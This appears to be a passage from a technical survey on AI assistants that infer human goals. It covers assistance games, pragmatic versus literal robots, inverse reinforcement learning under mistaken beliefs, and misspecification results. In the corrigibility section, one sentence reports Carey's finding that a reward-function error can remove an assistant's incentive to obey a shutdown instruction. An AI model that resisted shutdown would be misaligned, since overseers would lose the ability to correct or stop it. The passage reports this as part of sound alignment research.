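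The piKL builder took 245 actions alone and about 240 with either imitating assistant. With AssistanceZero it took 179, and the assistant built 26% of the house. The second imitating assistant learned from only nine recordings of the expert, so more recordings might have narrowed the gap.

### Helping real people

Laidlaw and colleagues then recruited 16 people. Each built one house five times. After a practice build, they built it alone, with the second imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant, in varying order. The participants did not know which assistant they had.

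Participants rated the assistants' helpfulness from 1 to 5, giving the imitator an average of 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the expert 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when building alone. This suggests that a model based on five people can be good enough to help others, at least when the houses are small and the design doesn't change. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) extends assistance games to goals that people express in ordinary language and that change during a conversation.

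### Two shapes and one block

AssistanceZero learns the design over many actions. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) study games in which a single action can reveal the human's whole goal. In their example, a human and a robot have already stacked one block on another and will each add one more. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

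The human goes first and places a block at the side. A literal robot assumes that the human builds as if alone. Someone who wants the wide shape must place the block at the side, while someone who wants the tall shape could start with either block, so the robot assumes they choose the side half the time. If the robot's initial belief in the wide shape is b, it becomes

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

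With b = 0.2, the robot's belief in the wide shape rises only to 0.33. The robot still assigns the tall shape a higher probability, so it places its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the human had started on top, the robot would have placed its block at the side, with the same result. Whenever b is below 1/3, a human who wants the wide shape can't get it, whichever block they choose.

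A human who anticipates the robot's reaction has a reason to choose differently. Suppose b is still 0.2 and this human expects the literal robot to act with a temperature λ of 1. The table shows the two players' average combined points.

| Human wants | Starts at the side | Starts on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

A human who wants the tall shape now prefers to place the first block on top, because placing it at the side might lead the robot to infer the wide shape. A pragmatic robot accounts for this preference and treats a block at the side as a signal that the human wants the wide shape. If the human always chooses the better option, one block is enough to make the robot certain of the intended shape.

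Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning gives the best possible joint plan under three conditions. Every goal must have signalling actions that no other goal shares. Signalling must lose no reward compared with working with a fully informed robot. Both players must act without error. The paperclip example fails the second condition because the informative choice loses 0.02.

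When the conditions hold, the computation needed to find the plan grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of human actions times the number of robot actions. That would still be infeasible for the Minecraft houses, which have 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs. The game has just over 20,000 possible actions, so a single action could not distinguish all of those designs. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave for later work the case where a goal takes several steps to reveal.

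### What the robot assumes about the builder

The human's block is the same in both calculations, but the literal robot's belief rises to 0.33 and the pragmatic robot's rises to 1. As with the pointing finger, the results differ because the learners model the teacher differently. Here the model has to cover the human's whole policy, including what they would have done if they had wanted something else.

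Suppose b is 0.2, this is also the true proportion of people who want the wide shape, and nobody makes random errors. The average scores are then:

| | Human just builds | Human chooses the block to inform |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pragmatic robot | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The pragmatic robot does better on average only if more than half of people choose their block to inform it. If only 1% of people want the wide shape, that threshold is about 98%. This fits Milli and Dragan's result that mistaking an ordinary builder for a teacher does more harm than the reverse.

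Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives people more control, even if its model of them is inaccurate. The example supports this in one respect. With b = 0.2, the literal robot fails everyone who wants the wide shape, and they can do nothing about it. The pragmatic robot fails only people who want the tall shape and start at the side, and they can avoid this by starting on top if they know that where they start matters.

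The paper tests the two robots through calculations on these two shapes, without human participants. The calculations show how a robot's belief in the wide shape changes after the human places a block at the side, for different starting beliefs and amounts of noise in the human's choices. The literal robot's belief never rises above 2b / (1 + b), while the pragmatic robot's approaches 1 as the noise decreases.

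The human may have to be extremely precise, though. With b = 0.2 and a human temperature of 0.2, the pragmatic robot's belief in the wide shape reaches 0.71, but with a temperature of 1 it reaches only 0.31. With b = 0.01, someone who wants the tall shape gains only 0.017 points by starting on top. The human's temperature would then have to be below about 0.004 for the robot to consider the wide shape more likely after seeing a block at the side. The proposed algorithm assumes no noise, so one block would take its belief from 1% to certainty.

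People and assistants could also develop such conventions through practice. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives learning rules for a human and an assistant who play repeatedly. In the long run, their average reward is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would earn. The researchers prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held assumption about computational difficulty is false. But the guarantee requires the human to follow a particular learning rule, so it depends on how people actually behave.

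### When the model of the user is wrong

Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of their eight simulated humans and tested it with all the others. In most cases, the assistant still reduced the human's work without leaving the house less complete. Assistants trained with piKL did best overall, and those trained with the two reward-trained builders did worst. Those two builders are nearly perfect, so practising with them prepares an assistant poorly for someone who builds slowly and makes mistakes.

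An assistant with a wrong model of its user can also do harm. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), simulated people were still learning which of several options gave the highest reward. Assistants that ignored this learning did worse than no assistance in almost every case. Assistants that assumed the wrong kind of learning generally did better than those that ignored it, but one kind of learner benefited only when the assistant had exactly the right model.

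Asking questions can make an assistant less dependent on its initial guess. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) applied assistance games to language models. Like MIGU, their assistant asks a question only if the answer is likely to be worth the bother. In household cooking tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of a simulated user's hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The researchers deliberately gave their assistant an inaccurate model of the simulated user and found it reasonably robust to the errors, but they have not yet tested it with real people.

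An assistant can also help without inferring the user's goal. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a coding assistant trained to increase what the user can do next, for example by writing routine code and leaving the important choices to the user. In a user study, programmers preferred it to a baseline assistant 78% of the time.

### Accepting correction

Participants in the Minecraft study were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. In one case, it built the walls too high, the human broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant broke the rest. The researchers had not programmed this response. The assistant uses any human action, including breaking a block, as evidence about the design.

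Suppose the assistant assigns a probability of 0.8 to the design including the top row of a wall. It expects a person to break a block in that row 30% of the time if the row isn't in the design, and 1% of the time if it is. After the person breaks one, the probability that the row is in the design falls to 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.06) = 0.12, so the assistant should remove the rest of the row. But if it overestimated the user's carelessness and assumed that people break correct blocks 20% of the time, the probability would fall only to 0.73, and it would give the correction too little weight and leave the other blocks in place.

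Whether users can correct an assistant also affects when it should ask questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested an assistant built on a small language model with ambiguous questions, where a wrong answer was easy to correct. When simulated users could correct its answers, the assistant asked fewer clarifying questions and needed less clarification in total, counting both questions and corrections.

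Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call their pragmatic robot corrigible because the human can steer it to either shape from any starting belief. This sense of corrigibility is narrower than accepting an order to stop, which their example doesn't include. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) shows that an error in an assistant's reward function can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown instruction.

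## When teacher and learner model the world differently

When a builder in Minecraft breaks a block, AssistanceZero can treat this as a correction because both see the same blocks and agree about what breaking one does. Many teachers and learners share much less. The teacher may be wrong about how the world works, overlook parts of it, care about things the learner can't see, or plan badly. A learner that doesn't allow for these differences can become confident of the wrong answer, and more observations may only make it more confident.

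### A pilot who misjudges gravity

Suppose a spacecraft is falling at 10 metres per second and the pilot wants to land softly. Each second, the engine can take 5 metres per second off the speed, while gravity adds 3. With the engine on, the craft slows by 2 metres per second each second and needs 25 metres to stop. But the pilot thinks gravity adds only 1, so expects to need 12.5 metres. The pilot fires the engine at that height and hits the ground at about 7 metres per second.

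A learner that assumes the pilot understands gravity must attribute the crash to random error or a wish to crash. If the learner knows that the pilot wants a soft landing, it can calculate that 12.5 metres would be the right height if the strength of gravity were 1.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, turned this idea into a general method. They assume that people act Boltzmann-rationally, but with values that depend on their own beliefs about what actions do:

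Q(s, a) = Σ T̃(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

T̃ is the person's believed transition function, R is the known reward for the task, V is the value of the next state, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The learner looks for the T̃ that makes the person's actions most probable. It has to infer T̃ from the actions because their outcomes reveal the real physics, not what the person expected.

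A learner can't tell how someone thinks the controls work by watching them head for a single target, because it could explain everything they do by supposing that they think every button leads straight there. With several targets, one set of beliefs has to explain the movements towards all of them. In one simulation, a user thought the arrow keys set an object's velocity, when they actually set its acceleration, so the user kept overshooting the target or leaving the field. From demonstrations with 49 targets, the method correctly inferred that this user thought the keys controlled velocity and ignored inertia.

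Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land between two flags. The learner compared 100 random settings of the game's physics and found that people steered as if the game ran more slowly than it did. An assistant used this finding to work out where the player expected each command to take the lander next, then gave the command that would bring it as close as possible to that point in the real game. It did not need to know the landing site. For the pilot above, such an assistant would fire the engine gently during the fall to cancel the extra gravity, then fire it harder than the pilot asked, if the engine could.

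Each person played 45 rounds with the assistant and 45 without. With the assistant, they made significantly more successful landings and crashed significantly less often. On a 7-point scale, their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

Reddy and colleagues take this as evidence that the inferred beliefs were accurate. But the assistance also cut the lander's average speed by 30%, which would help someone who understood the physics but reacted slowly. Comparing this assistance with an assistant that only slowed the lander down would show how much the inferred beliefs contributed. Reddy and colleagues also acknowledge that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort.

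### Odd beliefs or odd wishes

The method could find false beliefs because the researchers already knew what people wanted. Without that knowledge, beliefs and desires can be as hard to separate as goal and location were when the helper reached for a cup. For example, suppose a toy car is miswired so that pressing "left" turns it right. A child who presses "left" may know about the fault and want to go right, or may not know about it and want to go left.

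In a simulated grid, Reddy and colleagues also tested a method that inferred rewards and beliefs at the same time. It did better than chance but much worse than their own method, which first learned the beliefs from tasks with known rewards and then used those beliefs to infer unknown rewards.

Games are useful for studying beliefs because the rules largely fix the reward. In chess, for example, Rawat and Rust count a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. The same approach could be used for tennis serves. Suppose a player wins 60% of points after serving wide and 65% after serving down the middle, yet serves wide 73% of the time. If the player cares only about winning the point and has a temperature λ of 0.05, the Boltzmann formula implies that they believe the wide serve wins 5 percentage points more often, when it actually wins 5 points less often.

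This inference fails if the player has another reason to serve wide, such as a sore shoulder. Players also vary their serves to stay unpredictable, so a realistic analysis would have to cover the whole match and how the opponent adapts.

### Doors that the demonstrator overlooks

People can also have a correct but incomplete picture of a situation. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) give the example of Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only by cutting through an unlocked building. If Alice thinks all the buildings are locked, she goes to the restaurant, and an observer who knows about the unlocked building concludes that she prefers fast food.

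The researchers call Alice's simplified picture a construal. Their observer infers the reward function R and the construal T̃ together from her path ζ:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃)

Suppose the observer sees Alice in three neighbourhoods. In one, the bakery is on the open street and she goes there. In the other two, it is behind an unlocked building and she goes to the restaurant. When she thinks she can reach both, she picks her favourite 90% of the time, and when only one seems reachable, she goes there. An observer who assumes that she notices unlocked buildings compares 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 for the bakery with 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 for the restaurant, which gives a probability of 0.1 that she prefers the bakery. If the observer instead gives an even chance to her not noticing, the probability rises to 0.83. The two restaurant visits are then weak evidence of her taste, because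 she may have thought she had no choice.

Rane and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated mazes. Dark squares blocked the way, and lighter squares, called notches, let people through. When the demonstrator overlooked the notches and reached the preferred goal in only one of three mazes, standard IRL inferred the wrong goal with high confidence, while the joint method inferred the right one.

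They then showed the paths to 100 people and asked which goal each demonstrator preferred.

| Demonstrator | People who identified the preferred goal |
|---|---|
| Notices notches, prefers pink | 99% |
| Notices notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Overlooks notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Overlooks notches, prefers pink | 70% |

Overlooking notches matters only in the last case, which 30% of participants got wrong. The instructions had also explained that notches are hard to see, and that people always choose their preferred goal if they think they can reach it. So the experiment shows that most people can use this explanation when given it, but not that they would think of it themselves. The joint method's answers correlated with people's at 0.97, compared with 0.76 for standard IRL, but each correlation is based on only four cases.

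Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much a learner can lose by ignoring construals. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, the limit is 90 times the largest mismatch between the real transitions and the imagined ones. An overlooked door counts as a mismatch of 2, the maximum, so the limit is 180. That is too high to be useful, because no two policies in such a world can differ in value by more than 20. The limit is more informative for small errors. If the person is wrong about 1% of an action's outcomes, the mismatch is 0.02 and the limit is 1.8.

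### When the learner can't see what matters

In *Show or Tell?*, some teachers couldn't see the shapes and colours that their learners saw. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) studies the reverse case, where the learner can't see some of the features that determine the teacher's reward.

In one example, an agent moves left or right along a row of five cells worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner sees only whether the agent is in the middle cell. The best policy is to go right and then alternate between the last two cells, which earns 0.75 per step in the long run. A learner that matches the teacher's feature totals could instead go left and alternate between the first two cells, which earns −0.75. Both policies visit the middle cell equally often, so the learner can't tell them apart.

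A teacher who knows this can demonstrate something less ambitious, such as alternating between the middle cell and the one to its right, which earns 0.25 per step. The worst the learner can do by matching this is to alternate between the middle cell and the one to its left, which earns −0.25. This demonstration is safer, but a learner that is equally likely to go either way earns 0 on average after either demonstration.

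The teacher can do more by giving the learner a new feature, for example by adding a sensor to a robot. To decide which feature would help most, Haug and colleagues define the teaching risk:

ρ = max w* · v, over all v of length at most 1 with Av = 0

Here w* lists the true reward weights, scaled to length 1, and A describes how the learner sees the features. The condition Av = 0 means that v is a difference in features that the learner can't detect. The risk is therefore the largest change in reward that an undetectable difference of length 1 can cause.

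In the row of cells, the learner starts with a risk of 1, the maximum, because the one cell it can see has no effect on the reward. A detector for the rightmost cell lowers the risk to 0.77. A sensor that reads −1 anywhere left of the middle and 1 anywhere to the right lowers the risk to 0.32, because it distinguishes good cells from bad ones. It can't distinguish a cell worth 0.5 from one worth 1.

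If the learner matches the teacher perfectly on everything it can see, its reward differs from the teacher's by at most the teaching risk times the largest possible distance between two policies' feature totals. In simulated grids, learners often did well even when the risk was high, so this limit is usually too pessimistic. Still, teaching the feature that reduced the risk most worked much better than choosing one at random, and almost as well as simulating the learner with each available feature and picking the best.

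The method requires the teacher to know what the learner can't see. A driver demonstrating for a car can check which sensors it has, but may find it much harder to tell which features a neural network has learned to extract from the camera image.

### Why behaviour cannot separate values from biases

People may fail to get what they want because they have false beliefs, overlook options, procrastinate, follow habits or make arithmetic mistakes. A learner might try to infer all of these tendencies along with the person's values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate these tendencies from the person's values.

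They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into a policy. The planner includes all the person's skills and biases. The learner knows the policy π = p(R) and has to recover both parts. Consider a chess player who often loses. At least four explanations fit every move:

- the player wants to win but plays badly;
- the player wants nothing and makes these moves regardless;
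- the player wants to make exactly these moves and does so perfectly;
- the player wants to lose and systematically acts against that wish.

More games cannot rule out any of these four, because they all predict the same moves in every possible position. This problem is worse than the ambiguity in drivers' rewards, which a second road network can reduce. Without further assumptions, any policy the learner adopts will fall short under some reward function by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

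When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation must contain enough information to generate the player's moves. The second and third explanations need hardly anything else, since they take the moves as given and add a trivial planner or reward. The first must also specify what counts as a mistake and how large each mistake is, so it is probably longer. The fourth is about as long as the first, because it only reverses the sign of the reward and has the planner reverse it back.

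The claim that the sensible explanation is longer than the trivial ones is a conjecture, supported by evidence that human biases are intricate. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But the result about the opposite reward doesn't depend on this conjecture, because it requires only a programming language that can express a change of sign briefly.

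People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which do not come from observation alone. Even a weak one can help. Suppose the learner starts out believing that the player is 99 times as likely to want to win and play badly as to want to lose and act against that wish. Both explanations predict the same moves, so the odds stay at 99 to 1 however many games the learner watches. To deal with the two trivial explanations, the learner needs other assumptions, for example that people have reasons for their moves beyond making those particular moves.

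### Which wrong assumptions do the most harm

Most IRL methods avoid this problem by assuming a planner, and the assumption is always somewhat wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors in the standard assumptions still let a learner succeed. They assume the learner has unlimited data and can consider any reward function. It succeeds if its inferred reward has the same best policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, ranks all policies in the same order.

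| The learner assumes that the teacher | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| always acts optimally | None | Can't guarantee the ranking even without errors |
| is Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the best actions are still the most likely | A wrong temperature |
| balances reward against randomness (maximum causal entropy) | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

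A wrong temperature does no harm here because it only changes the scale of the inferred rewards. A learner that assumes a temperature twice as high as the true one infers rewards twice as large, which leaves every comparison between policies unchanged. The finding that overestimating people's rationality damages reward learning is consistent with this, because a real learner has limited data and usually considers only a limited range of rewards, so it can't always correct a wrong temperature by rescaling.

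None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transitions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies identically. They proved that if the learner has the discount factor or the transitions even slightly wrong, there is no guarantee that the difference between the inferred and true reward functions is below 0.5. In 2022, they had expected that a slight error in either would lead to only a slight error in the inferred preferences.

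A small error in the discount factor a learner assumes can lead to bad advice. Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.9 chooses between an immediate reward worth 100 and a later one worth 111.2 when it arrives. The later reward is worth 0.9 × 111.2 = 100.08 today, so the person slightly prefers it and, at a temperature of 1, chooses it 52% of the time. A learner that sees the same choices but assumes a discount factor of 0.91 infers that the later reward is worth 109.98 when it arrives. An adviser who combined that figure with the person's real discount factor would value the later reward at 98.98 today and wrongly recommend the immediate one.

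The error in the later reward is only about 1%, but it reverses the preference because the two options were almost equally good. The theorems prove that such cases exist, not that they are typical. Their measure of difference also does not account for how much is at stake. Two people who prefer opposite roads by 0.01 count as completely different, even though a wrong guess would hardly matter to either.

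Skalse and Abate accept that other measures might allow weaker guarantees, and that limiting the possible rewards might help. In an extreme case from their earlier paper, only one transition has any reward. A wrong discount factor then does no harm, because the best policy is the same for every discount factor. But the learner has to know that the true reward has this form, which is another assumption that behaviour alone can't confirm.

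### Closed cafés and late papers

The theorems don't show which errors are common in practice. Steinhardt and Evans give everyday examples in an essay on the Alignment Forum. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew this infers that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps resetting a forgotten password, the learner infers that they like resetting passwords. If someone takes a drug that doesn't work, they may believe it does, have picked up the wrong pill or want one of its side effects, and each explanation implies different preferences.

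They work through procrastination in more detail. Alice has nine days to write a paper and finishes it on the last one. A fully rational person who cared about the paper would write it on the first day, since waiting would leave them slightly worse off. But suppose Alice divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + d. Writing the paper is worth −1 on the day she does it and brings a reward worth 2.5 the day after. Writing it today is therefore worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her, while writing it tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33, so she puts it off. She makes the same calculation every morning until the last day, when she writes the paper because that is still better than giving up.

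Steinhardt and Evans simulated two learners watching Alice. One assumed that she was rational apart from random errors. After six days, it was very confident that she didn't care about the paper. When she finished it on the last day, the learner attributed her whole history to a high rate of random error and was about as uncertain as it had been at the start. The other allowed for the possibility that she discounted the future in this inconsistent way, and it never became confident that she didn't care.

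In Milli and Dragan's example, the better predictor was worse at inferring causes, and the same can happen with long-term plans. If someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100, a learner that thinks they enjoy boring work predicts their actions correctly 99% of the time. A learner that understands the goal but makes a few small errors about how people pursue it could predict less accurately. Online records make this more likely because they often leave out the last day. For example, they may show a student reading course notes every evening but omit the exam.

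### Learning how people go wrong

One response is to give the learner a model of each known bias, as Steinhardt and Evans did for Alice, but this works only for biases that someone has already described accurately. The alternative is to learn from data how people plan. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 with a neural network that can represent many kinds of planner. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the work assumed that people are close to noisily rational, so the network could start from there and adapt to their behaviour. It also assumed that the learner could first study people on tasks with known rewards, as Reddy and colleagues' learner did.

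*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) goes further by leaving out the planner. It trains a model to predict reward directly from behaviour, using examples for which the reward is known. If these include enough people like Alice, the model can learn that someone who relaxes for eight days may still care about the paper. This does not contradict the impossibility result, because the known rewards provide information that behaviour alone does not. The method requires that the people in the examples choose in the same way as the people whose rewards the model later infers, and that someone supply the true rewards. An experimenter can do this by paying participants for reaching a goal, but has no similar way to find out how much people value friendship or privacy.

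A learner can also ask the user questions. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) uses this approach when the user and the machine may have different models of the task. Because of these differences, the user may leave part of what they want unstated. Someone who thinks that every route to the station passes the post office may ask a robot only to go to the station, expecting it to post a letter on the way. If the robot knows a shorter route that doesn't pass the post office, it needs to find out whether the post office matters.

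*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) deals with demonstrators who neglect something because they aren't thinking about it. Suppose a person shows a robot how to carry a cup past a laptop. They keep the cup well away but let it tilt. Standard IRL treats both behaviors as equally deliberate, so the robot infers that tilting is probably fine. The 2026 method gives each feature its own noise level. The robot identifies features that the demonstrations leave unclear and asks the person to attend to them in new demonstrations. The method then assumes little noise for those features and a lot for the rest.

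Suppose the person either doesn't mind tilting or dislikes it by 1 unit, with equal prior probability. If the robot assumes a temperature of 0.5 for tilting, one tilted cup lowers the probability that the person minds from 0.5 to 0.19. If it assumes that the person wasn't paying attention to tilting, with a temperature of 10, the probability only falls to 0.49. The robot then asks the person to demonstrate again, paying attention to tilting, and the person holds the cup upright. If the robot uses a temperature of 0.5 for this second demonstration, the probability rises from 0.49 to 0.63. If it had used 0.5 for both demonstrations, the probability would have been only 0.30.

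In the paper's tests, targeted requests worked better than asking about random features or passively collecting more demonstrations. The high noise level for the other features is also important, because a person concentrating on keeping the cup upright may carry it over the laptop. But the robot can ask about tilting only if tilting is already one of its features. Otherwise it is like the learner that sees only the middle cell, and someone has to add the missing feature first.
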